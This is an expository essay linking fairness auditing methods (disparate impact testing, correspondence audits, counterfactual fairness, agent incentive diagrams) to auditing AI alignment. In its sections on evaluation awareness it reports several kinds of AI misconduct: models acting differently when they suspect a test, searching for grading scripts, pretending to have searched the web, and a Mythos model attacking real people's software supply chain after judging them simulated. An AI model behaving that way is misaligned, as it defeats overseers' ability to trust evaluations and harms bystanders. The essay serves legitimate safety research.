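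Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 10.62% of those with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants. These positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants. Grouping positions by occupation hid most of the adverse impact. The games contained no names or other overt signs of race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model it built.

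These figures probably understate the disparity, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, and positions where too few applicants reported it had to be excluded. The figures also depend on a correction for testing hundreds of positions at once. Without that correction, 17.6% of positions would have shown adverse impact against Black applicants.

Under employment law, an auditor examines each job separately because employers hire for one job at a time. An auditor of a general-purpose AI model has no such natural unit. A low overall rate of harmful behaviour could hide a high rate in one kind of task, but the auditor can divide tasks in endless ways, and each further division leaves fewer cases in each category.

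### Equal by one measure, unequal by another

Outcomes can be unequal even when a model makes no errors. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply to the lender, and 80 people in group X would repay but only 50 in group Y. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve 80% of group X and 50% of group Y, a ratio of 0.63, and fail the four-fifths rule.

Now suppose the model makes mistakes, but at the same rate for both groups. It approves 90% of applicants who would repay and 10% of those who would not. It then approves 74 people from group X, of whom 2 default, and 50 from group Y, of whom 5 default. The approval rates differ even though the error rates are equal, and an approved applicant from group Y is almost four times as likely to default as one from group X.

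Unless the predictor is perfect or the groups' underlying rates are equal, changing the model can fix one of these inequalities only by creating another. In *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that under these conditions a predictor cannot give groups the same false positive rate, the same false negative rate and the same share of positive predictions that are correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

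The same difficulty arises in alignment. An assistant that refuses dangerous requests should refuse more questions about explosives than about cooking, so a difference in refusal rates is not evidence of a fault. The auditor has to compare rates of mistaken refusal or mistaken compliance, which requires knowing which answers were mistakes. The auditor can find this out for many tasks, but not for the code in Friedl and colleagues' example, because the human engineer cannot see its faults.

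### Generative models and agents

A lender's model approves or rejects applicants, so it is clear what a disparate impact test should count. A chatbot produces text, and its effect on a person's job or loan may depend on how someone else uses that text. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) presents an early set of case studies showing how this can mislead auditors. In one, a model performed equally well across demographic groups by a standard measure, but using its output could still lead an employer to select fewer Black and Hispanic candidates than white ones.

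The other case studies concern the test conditions. Results from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, varied enough with the method that an unfair model could pass. A model's behaviour in single exchanges did not reliably predict its behaviour in longer conversations. Users could also change a model's fairness after the audit by adjusting the settings that control how it samples words. Zollo and colleagues warn that developers may, even unintentionally, choose a test that makes their model look fair, which is known as d-hacking. These problems would also affect tests for harmful behaviour.

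Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, tested models' decisions instead of their text. They wrote fictional profiles of job candidates, loan applicants and patients, and gave each profile six different names, chosen to suggest a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. Four models then made 7,909 decisions. Depending on the condition, a model decided at once, reasoned step by step first, simulated a debate between an advocate and a sceptic, or could ask for more information. Each decision used a single call to the model without tools, so the benchmark does not cover agents that act over many steps.

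Morla and colleagues' most useful result for alignment is statistical. Model scores vary from run to run, so an auditor needs to know how much difference to expect from noise. The team first estimated this by running the same profile twice and comparing the scores. The gap between the highest and lowest of the six groups was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for a substantial disparity.

Almost all of the difference was an artefact, because the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is usually larger than the gap between two. For normally distributed scores, the average gap is 1.13 standard deviations with two draws and 2.53 with six, so an unbiased model would produce a ratio of about 2.25 between the two gaps. An alignment researcher who compared a model's harm rates on six tasks and reported the widest gap could make the same mistake.

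Little evidence of disparate impact remained after the correction. Two combinations of model and task had wide gaps between groups but no consistent ordering of them. Four hiring combinations had a consistent ordering, but the effect was at most about a third the size of the ordinary variation between runs. In all four, candidates with names suggesting white men received the lowest scores, which matches the direction of the effects Arcuschin and colleagues found. Three of the four models came from one company, and Morla and colleagues do not present these results as a general finding about agents.

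### Rates of harmful action

The alignment counterpart compares how often a model acts harmfully across tasks, users or the people who stand to benefit. If an assistant that reviews contracts concealed a serious problem in 1% of contracts from most companies but in 10% of those from its own developer, an auditor could establish the difference by counting and would have good reason to suspect that the assistant favours its developer.

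The four-fifths rule flags a disparity when one group's rate of favourable outcomes is less than 80% of another's, so it can miss large differences in harm. Suppose an assistant reviews 99% of other companies' contracts honestly but only 90% of its developer's. The ratio is 0.91, which passes, although dishonest reviews are ten times as common for the developer's contracts. The ratio stays close to 1 whenever favourable outcomes are very common in both groups, so an alignment test has to compare the rates of harm directly. It also needs a different threshold, because a single serious harm may matter more than a large relative difference in trivial ones.

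Mishra and colleagues' experiment with a harmful option shows that such comparisons can work. Their model behaved badly a little under half the time on average across both positions, but sorting the cases by position showed that it did so only when the harmful act was option A.

But the researchers already knew to sort by position, because they had trained the model on questions whose answer was always A. One of the AuditBench models gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. An auditor who sorted its conversations by the user's employer could find this by counting, but one who hadn't thought to do so would just see a model that is sometimes too generous. Disparate impact testing doesn't require a theory of why a model misbehaves, but the auditor still needs some idea of which variable to sort by.

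Even a clear disparity does not show which goal an agent is pursuing. If researchers sorted CoinRun levels by the distance between the coin and the right-hand wall, they would presumably find that the agent collects fewer coins when the two are far apart. This would show that the agent was not pursuing the coin, but it would not show whether the agent was running right or heading for the wall.

A model that can tell when it is being tested could treat every group well only during the audit. An auditor can look for this by treating tests and ordinary use as two groups and comparing the model's behavior in each.

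### Rare failures

Selection rates in hiring are usually high enough to estimate from a few hundred applications, but the failures that most worry alignment researchers may be so rare that their rates are hard to estimate.

Suppose a model does nothing harmful in 1,000 independent trials. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is 5% when p is about 0.003. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. A model with that rate would fail about 3,000 times in a million uses.

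As a rule of thumb, n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' 300 acceptable runs rule out a rate above 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about 3 million trials without a failure.

Comparing groups takes even more trials. Suppose a model acts harmfully once in 10,000 tasks for one group of users and three times in 10,000 for another. In 10,000 trials per group, the auditor should expect one harmful action in the first group and three in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The auditor would need roughly 38,000 trials per group for a 50% chance of a statistically significant result.

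The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Bommasani and colleagues used hiring data to simulate what would happen if applicants applied more widely to jobs that pymetrics screened. If the models' decisions had been independent, 10 applications would have been enough to bring an applicant's chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. It took 25 because the models tended to reject the same people. A thousand similar prompts to a single model may likewise provide much less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

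Misgeneralized goals create a more basic problem because their failures are concentrated in certain situations. A thousand runs without a failure in the CoinRun agent's training levels would put its failure rate below 0.3%, but only for levels with the coin at the far right.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) describes three steps that American courts generally follow under Title VII. The plaintiff first has to show that a practice has a disparate impact, which does not settle the case on its own. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff has to prove that the employer could have used a less discriminatory alternative that serves the same purpose without undue hardship.

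For a predictive model, Cen and colleagues represent this as a graph with the model's error on one axis and the disparity between groups on the other. A curve marks the best available combinations. If the employer's model lies on the curve, reducing the disparity increases the error. If it lies well away from the curve, the employer could have used a fairer model with the same accuracy.

Developers face a similar choice whenever several models score equally in training but might behave differently elsewhere. In legal terms, the developer of the CoinRun agent could not defend its habit of running right as a necessity, because an agent that seeks the coin earns just as much reward in training. It seems sensible to train several candidates, test each in new situations and keep the one that causes the least harm.

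The comparison is limited because a court can measure disparity on ordinary test data, whereas agents with different goals may behave identically on anything that resembles their training. There may also be no good candidate to choose. If the coin is always by the wall in the training levels, every agent may learn to run right, and training more agents would not help. Changing the data might help, as it did when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2% of levels.

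Choosing a model by its test results also weakens the evidence those results provide. Suppose a developer trains 20 models that all have a true failure rate of 0.3%, and runs 1,000 independent trials on each. Each model has a 5% chance of showing no failures, but there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 will show none. A developer who released a model with no failures and reported only its result would be d-hacking, perhaps without realizing it. Testing the chosen model again on fresh cases corrects for this.

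Outsiders have a harder task than developers because plaintiffs usually lack the computing power to train a rival model, and companies protect their data and models as trade secrets. To address this, Cen and colleagues derive a formula for the curve of best combinations. A plaintiff can fit the formula by training as few as seven small models, then extrapolate to the size of the disputed model. The plaintiff would need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and the amount of data used to train it.

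Tests of the formula have so far used only synthetic data, and the formula covers only one measure of fairness and one of accuracy. Extending the method to misgeneralized goals would be risky, because small models may not learn the same goals as large ones. Mishra and colleagues found such a difference between Llama 3.1-8B and some larger models.

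## Comparing behaviour in tests and in use

To find out whether a language model behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, an auditor has to give it the same task in a test and in ordinary use. Fairness researchers have long used a similar method, the correspondence audit, in which they send employers matched fictitious applications and count the replies.

### Matched applications

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago newspapers with fictitious résumés. They randomly assigned each résumé a name that sounded white or African American, so that résumé quality could not explain a difference in replies. Résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks. According to NBER's summary of the study, *Employers' Replies to Racial Names*, applicants with white-sounding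 names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African American-sounding names about 15.

A much larger audit shows how much employers differ. In *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2021) sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 large companies. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The average gap between men and women was not statistically significant, but the gap varied between companies with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points, so some companies favoured men and others favoured women. An average over AI models could hide opposite tendencies in the same way.

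These audits work because employers don't know that the applications are fictitious. An employer who recognised them could reply to everyone and appear fair. Researchers can't assume that a language model will fail to recognise a test, so they make "being tested" the attribute that varies, keeping the task the same and changing only whether it looks like a test. One weakness of this approach is that a model may not believe a statement that a request is real, whereas employers have little reason to doubt the name on a résumé.

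### One task, three framings

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, wrote two paraphrases of each of 20 test items. They introduced each paraphrase as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. The three introductions were otherwise identical and came from the same speaker. Each model answered every version seven times, once with no randomness in its choice of words and six times with some, for a total of 20 × 2 × 3 × 7 = 840 responses per model.

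For each item, the effect of the evaluation framing on refusals is

Δ = ½ [(E₁ − N₁) + (E₂ − N₂)]

where E₁ and N₁ are the refusal rates for the first paraphrase under the evaluation and neutral framings, and E₂ and N₂ are the rates for the second. Suppose a model refuses the first paraphrase six times out of seven under the evaluation framing and four times under the neutral one, and refuses the second paraphrase five times under both. Then Δ is ½ × 2/7, or about 14 percentage points.

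The paraphrases are there because harmless changes of wording can also change a model's answers. A framing effect is more convincing if it is larger than the difference in answers between two paraphrases under the same framing. Burnat and Davidson planned this comparison but left it for a larger study.

The results for OLMo-3-Instruct, an open-weight model from the Allen Institute for AI, were as follows.

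| Framing | Refused | Gave harmful help |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 59.3% | 3.6% |
| Live request | 55.0% | 7.1% |
| Neither | 47.5% | 6.4% |

The model refused 11.8 points more often under the evaluation framing than under the neutral one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The difference between the evaluation and live framings, which matters more for predicting behaviour in use, was only 4.3 points and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.141). Harmful help was significantly rarer under the evaluation framing than under the live one, but the counts were small, at 10 and 20 responses. One item accounted for 29 of the 48 harmful responses across all three framings.

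Four other models, Mistral Small 3.2, Phi-3.5-mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1, showed the opposite pattern, refusing between 7 and 20 points less often under the evaluation framing than under the live one. The base version of OLMo-3 did the same. The Allen Institute trained this raw text predictor further to make the assistant, so the result suggests that the later training reversed the tendency. Burnat and Davidson suspect that this training included many refusals in evaluation-like settings, but they did not examine the data.

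The choice of judge also affected the results. The first judge model assessed whether a response helped with the harmful task, while the second, Llama Guard 3, assessed whether it contained unsafe material. With Llama Guard 3, the effect in OLMo-3-Instruct was in the same direction, but most of the differences between model families were no longer significant.

### Why a neutral framing matters

A larger experiment, reported in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (Garg, Mitra and colleagues, 2026), found a more consistent effect across four models, tested in English and five Indian languages. Adding a note that the conversation was a formal safety evaluation raised refusals of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average, and refusals of harmless requests by 3.9. Refusals of harmful requests rose in every combination of model and language. Garg and colleagues call their baseline a deployment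 condition, but it only told the model that it was a helpful assistant. Their result is therefore comparable to OLMo's 11.8 points, and it does not contradict Burnat and Davidson, who found the opposite tendency when they explicitly told other models that a request was live.

Garg and colleagues also separated testing from monitoring. A note that responses were logged to improve the service raised refusals of harmful requests by 2.5 points. A note that an AI safety team would review the logs raised them by 7.1 points, even though it did not mention a test. The models may have inferred from the second note that they were being tested, but any mention of safety might also make a model more careful with harmful requests. Burnat and Davidson acknowledge the same problem with their phrase "internal safety evaluation".

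*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) shows why such comparisons need a neutral framing. Across 35 models, the average rate of compliance with harmful requests was 18.0% when the request was given plainly, 13.2% when the prompt said that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% when the prompt said that the situation was real. A researcher who compared only the last two framings would find a difference of one percentage point and might conclude that framing hardly matters, even though each reduced compliance by about five or six percentage points.

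These averages also complicate the usual worry that models behave better in tests. Models complied less when told about a grader than when told nothing, which fits the worry, but they complied least when told that the situation was real. Some models may respond more carefully when the prompt implies that their answer could hurt someone. If so, a safety test would make them look slightly worse than they are in use.

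### What models know about being tested

A framing experiment controls what the researcher tells the model, but the model may already have classified the conversation as a test or as real use. The simplest way to find out is to show it a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) did this with 12 models and 746 conversations. It measured success by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among the models tested from each company, the newest scored highest.

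Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, because the question alerts the model to the possibility of a test. This assumes that the model answers honestly. They also distinguish a model's ability to recognise a test from its tendency to act on that recognition, and their benchmark does not measure that tendency.

Researchers can also look for signs of evaluation awareness in a model's activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair suggested that the model was talking to a real user, and the other suggested that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations within the pairs to get a direction, and the probe measures how far a new prompt's activations lie along it. In all six open-weight models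 they tested, the probe distinguished benchmark questions from real chats with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer.

The same models rarely mentioned a test. A judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses to questions from an honesty benchmark. The probe did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The correlation between its scores and such mentions stayed below 0.19 and was mostly no stronger than for a random direction. Heidari and colleagues could still make some models mention being tested more often by pushing the models' activations towards the evaluation side, so the direction has some influence on what the models write.

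Some of this apparent awareness may only be recognition of a format, because benchmark questions look different from ordinary chat. Nayan and colleagues checked this with prompts that paired each format with each purpose, such as a real request laid out like a benchmark question. The instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B scored 0.676 on ordinary test and chat transcripts but only 0.508 on these prompts, barely above chance. The best model scored 0.622 on them. Rewriting prompts reduced the performance of probes less than that of the models' own answers, so a model can still represent the distinction internally when it answers wrongly.

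Nayan and colleagues conclude that evaluation awareness is several loosely related things. They measured whether a model could identify tests, whether framing changed its behaviour and whether changing its activations had an effect. Only 1 of 15 correlations between their measures was significant, so a model's score on one measure is a poor guide to its scores on the others.

The distinction between recognising a test and disclosing that recognition also matters for figures about the most capable models. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions. An auditor who relied on what the models wrote would have thought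 that awareness was declining when it had increased.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When Anthropic audited its newer Claude Mythos 5.2, it used interpretability tools to look for cases where the model's awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the company says little about which way those choices changed or by how much.

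### Four explanations for a difference

A model that behaves differently in a test may be hiding something. The best evidence for this comes from experiments that change the model's awareness of being tested but not the task. Hobbhahn, of the testing organisation Apollo Research, reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that removing this awareness increased covert harmful behaviour and adding it reduced such behaviour. Differences in the wording of the task cannot explain this. But a model that pursued only high grades might behave the same way, and Hobbhahn also describes models searching for grading scripts and reasoning about what the grader will reward. Such reward-seeking does not require the model to have a separate goal to protect.

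Ordinary sensitivity to wording is a simpler explanation for a difference in behaviour, and it is hard to exclude in framing experiments because changing the framing also changes the wording. Paraphrases that keep the framing the same provide a baseline for the effect of wording alone. Harmless requests help too, since a phrase that made a model refuse everything more often would raise refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts.

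A model may also have seen the test, or something like it, in its training data. It could then give a learned response to a familiar item without any general idea of being tested. Burnat and Davidson propose checking whether the framing effect persists for the items a model is least likely to have seen, but the pilot did not include this check.

The fourth explanation is that models do what they think researchers expect. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in deployment and then asked whether they were being evaluated. The models still answered "evaluation" 15% to 55% of the time, depending on the model and the style of the prompt. Baek and colleagues argue that a scheming model that suspects it is being evaluated should behave well even when told that nobody is monitoring it. But models misbehave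 when told this, so they may be acting out the misalignment that safety researchers seem to be looking for.

The same figures weaken this argument, because they mean that the models accepted the deployment story in 45% to 85% of cases, which leaves a scheming model many occasions to misbehave. Asking the question may also have created some of the suspicion. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a sophisticated schemer might misbehave despite signs of a test if it thought the signs were unreliable. Their more useful result is that current methods of reading and altering activations could not distinguish sycophancy from scheming in one open-weight model. An auditor who finds that a model behaves differently in tests and in use therefore cannot yet tell which of the two is the cause.

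Believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. During a cybersecurity evaluation at UK AISI in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software supply chain of real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation.

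Newer models behaved better in this investigation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI also disagree about whether this was due to better training or greater awareness of the test.

### Awareness often changes little

Many models that can recognise a test behave much the same in tests as in use. In Nayan and colleagues' experiment, compliance with harmful requests changed significantly in only 21 of 140 combinations of model and framing. Garg and colleagues cite two further studies. Sheshadri, Hughes and colleagues (2025) found a difference in compliance above 1% in only 5 of 25 models, and Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found that a model's stated awareness of being tested has a limited effect on its behaviour.

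Other work has found larger effects, in both directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) notes that altering models' awareness of tests changed their safety-relevant behaviour by amounts that varied between models, and that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. It also describes a model that researchers trained to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to its Python code in tests but not in deployment. Because they know what this model does when it recognises a test, they can use it to check whether a method for detecting or suppressing awareness works. As with the planted behaviours in AuditBench, success here is only modest evidence that a method would work on goals a model learned by accident.

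### Replaying real conversations

The closest counterpart to a fictitious résumé is a task that a model cannot distinguish from ordinary use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, deleted everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. Because the user's words were real, the model had no test scenario to recognise.

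In each group of traditional evaluations, GPT-5.2 labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. The clues included exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. For the replayed conversations, the share labelled as tests and two other measures of evaluation awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real use.

Replays also predicted behaviour after release better than traditional tests did. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, replays correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, against 54% for prompts that OpenAI had selected because they had caused trouble before. Replays predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates had not changed since the previous model was about as accurate overall. The worst error was for using the web browser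 as a calculator while pretending to have searched, which was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay system and the real one.

Outsiders can do a weaker version of this with public chat data, but only the developer has the recent conversations that work best. The method also covers only situations that users have already brought to a model. A misgeneralized goal that appears when a model gains new capabilities could go undetected no matter how many old conversations are used.

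### When the framings make no difference

Suppose a model misbehaves more often when it believes that nobody is testing it. The difference an auditor observes is then roughly

observed difference = (s_test − s_live) × true difference

where s_test and s_live are the shares of prompts on which the model suspects a test under each framing. The true difference is how much more often the model misbehaves when it suspects nothing.

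If the model suspects a test on every prompt with the evaluation label and on 95% of those with the live label, a true difference of 20 points shrinks to 1 point. With the pilot's 280 responses per framing, the auditor might see three harmful responses under one label and none under the other, which could easily be chance. A model that behaved well everywhere would produce much the same result. Such a null result is therefore very weak evidence that the model behaves the same way in tests and in use, even if it never mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it.

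Replayed conversations make a null result more informative. If GPT-5.2's labels reflected what it suspected while working, comparing traditional tests with real conversations would preserve about 19 of the 20 points. The auditor would then have to match the tasks in some other way, because tests and real conversations usually differ in both content and appearance.

Even a convincing null result shows only that a model's behaviour does not depend on whether it suspects a test. The CoinRun agent would pass this comparison because it runs to the right whether or not anyone is testing it.

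## Counterfactual fairness and the theory of agent incentives

A paired test can miss earlier discrimination, because an applicant's race or sex may already have affected the details that the test keeps the same. Counterfactual fairness accounts for those earlier effects, so checking it requires a causal model. Alignment researchers use similar models to work out which facts an AI system will respond to, and a theorem connects the two uses.

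### A biased test

*Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines its fairness requirement using a structural causal model. The model has background variables, which nothing else in the model causes, and observable variables, such as a test score. Each observable variable has an equation that calculates it from its causes. An intervention replaces one of these equations with a fixed value and leaves the others unchanged.

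Suppose a test scores members of a favoured group at their ability plus 10 points, and everyone else at their ability. The pass mark is 65. An applicant outside the favoured group scores 60 and fails. Checking whether the decision was counterfactually fair takes three steps.

1. Infer the background factors from the facts. Someone from the other group who scores 60 has an ability of 60.
2. Change the attribute. The applicant now belongs to the favoured group and has the same ability.
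3. Recompute whatever depends on the attribute. The score becomes 60 + 10 = 70, which is a pass.

The decision changes, so it was unfair to this applicant. The bias changes the result only for people with an ability of at least 55 but below 65. A paired test would not detect it, because two applicants with a score of 60, one from each group, would both fail.

In most cases the background factors cannot be inferred exactly, so the formal definition uses probabilities. A predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if

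P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every decision y and every alternative value a′ of the protected attribute A. U stands for the background factors and X for the person's other observed features. Both sides start from the facts about the actual person. The left side keeps the person's attribute as it is, and the right side changes it.

Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things the attribute does not affect. In the example, the attribute does not affect ability, which an examiner can recover by subtracting 10 points from the favoured group's scores. The examiner has to know each applicant's group to do this.

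Removing the protected attribute can make a decision less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer who charges more for red cars because aggressive drivers prefer them. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than anyone else, so the insurer overcharges them. In a linear model, adding race as an input solves the problem. The insurer can then separate the effect of race on car colour from the effect of aggression, and charge only for aggression.

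"Counterfactual Fairness" tests the method on survey data from 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. It assumes that race and sex affect all of these scores. A model with every input had a typical error of 0.873, and leaving out race and sex raised it to 0.894. The two counterfactually fair models had errors of 0.918 and 0.929, about 5% and 6% above the full model.

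These models are fair only if the assumed equations are correct, and Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data generally cannot establish this. Suppose half of each group passes a test. Group membership might make no difference to anyone, or it might affect everyone, so that those who pass would have failed as members of the other group and those who fail would have passed. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random would find that half of each group passed in either case, so it could not show whether the test was fair to everyone or unfair to everyone.

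### From unfair decisions to incentives

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) extends structural causal models to agents. Its diagrams include a decision, the information available when the agent makes it, and a utility that the agent is trained to maximise. A policy specifies what the agent does given each possible set of information.

A policy responds to a variable if setting that variable to a different value would change the decision in at least one possible situation. The variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a model with a single decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to an attribute if and only if the attribute has a response incentive.

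One half of the proof starts with an optimal policy that is counterfactually fair. This policy may choose at random between several decisions, so Everitt and colleagues replace it with one that always takes the first of those decisions in some fixed order. The new policy is still optimal, because an optimal policy only randomises between equally good decisions. Because the original policy is fair, changing the attribute doesn't change the set of decisions it might make, so the first one stays the same too. So some optimal policy does not respond to the attribute, which means there is no response incentive. For the other half, if there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes, and that policy is counterfactually fair.

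When an attribute has a response incentive, every optimal policy is unfair, so better training does not remove the unfairness. The designer has to change the objective or the information the system receives.

A designer can often check for this risk from the diagram alone. The designer first deletes each link from an observation to the decision if the observation adds no information about the utility once the agent knows its decision and its other observations. A response incentive is then possible if and only if a chain of arrows still leads from the attribute to the decision.

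Everitt and colleagues apply this test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their imaginary cohort, race affects which high school a student attends, which affects the student's education and therefore later grades. Gender affects none of these. The link from gender to the prediction does not improve accuracy, so the test deletes it. The link from high school stays, leaving a chain from race through high school to the prediction. The predictor therefore has an incentive to be unfair with respect to race but not gender. Hiding the high school from the predictor removes this incentive but makes the predictions less accurate.

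*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, gives an example from outside fairness. A lecturer who wants students to do well in a test is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The number of graduate students in the class has a response incentive, because the lecturer knows it and it affects attendance. Student illness would matter too, but it has no response incentive because the lecturer cannot know about it in advance. The reviews of a recent paper have none either, because they have no bearing on the test, although the lecturer knows them.

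In alignment, a response incentive can be desirable. For example, Everitt and colleagues note that an AI system should have an incentive to respond to a shutdown button. Designers can use the same calculation to check whether a training objective requires a response they want or one they fear. The calculation requires a correct causal diagram, but designers often know much of the structure because they built the system. The test does not measure how strong an incentive is.

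### Rewarding only some effects

Counterfactual fairness blocks every route by which an attribute could affect a decision, while path-specific fairness blocks only the routes someone has judged unfair. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler et al., 2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race on how well prepared applicants are for college, but rejects its effect on test scores through access to test coaching. The committee would ask whether its decisions would change if only the effect of race through coaching were different.

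Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use the same idea to change what an agent gains from its actions, by blocking certain routes from the agent's decision to its reward. For example, a recommendation system rewarded for clicks can increase its reward by making its users' tastes more predictable. Designers could penalise this if they could specify which changes in taste are bad, but that is hard. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to damage through deliberate manipulation.

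Ordinary training maximises the reward U(a, Z_a), where a is the agent's action and Z_a is the delicate part of the world after that action. A path-specific objective instead maximises U(a, Z_ā), where Z_ā is the delicate part as it would have been after some default action ā. The agent still gets credit for its other effects, but it gains nothing by changing the delicate part.

In the paper's first experiment, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective values the short path as if the person were still there, which makes it worthless, so it takes the long path. If the person is already in the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short path.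 It therefore responds to the person's position but has no incentive to change it.

The second experiment simulated a recommendation system with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, and treated users' preferences as delicate. Path-specific training slowed the drift in those preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. It did not stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat.

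Removing an incentive to cause harm is not enough if harm also arises as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues call the delicate part stable when actions that are not aimed at it are unlikely to damage it. Their method is safe only if the delicate part is stable. A single counterexample can show that it is unstable, but they know of no good way to prove that it is stable.

The objective is also hard to calculate outside a simulator. Suppose a recommendation makes a user more active, which leads to more clicks the next day but also changes the user's opinions. The objective should count the clicks that come directly from the extra activity and ignore those that come from the changed opinions. To separate them, the designer needs to know how often a more active user would click if that user still had the opinions of a less active one, and no experiment can produce such a user. Farquhar and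 colleagues note that experiments can identify path-specific effects over one step, but identifying effects over several steps requires a simulator or further assumptions.

### Optimal policies and learned goals

All of these results describe policies that are optimal for a stated objective, whereas a misgeneralized goal is a learned objective that differs from the stated one. For example, suppose the agent in a simplified CoinRun sees where the coin and the wall are, chooses once to go left or right, and gets a reward if it reaches the coin. The diagram has a chain from the coin's position to the decision, and the position affects the reward, so a response incentive is possible. But if the coin is on the right in every training level, always going right is optimal and doesn't respond to the coin, so there is no response incentive. Putting the coin on the left in 2% of levels creates one,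 because every optimal policy must then go left in those levels. This is one way to understand why Langosco and colleagues' fix worked.

The wall has no response incentive in either version, because an optimal policy can ignore it. But when the coin is always beside the wall, an optimal policy can also head for the wall, and the CoinRun agent learned to do something like this. The university's predictor could likewise use gender without an incentive to do so. The theorem identifies only the responses that an objective requires, so the test can miss a misgeneralized goal that comes from responses the objective merely permits.

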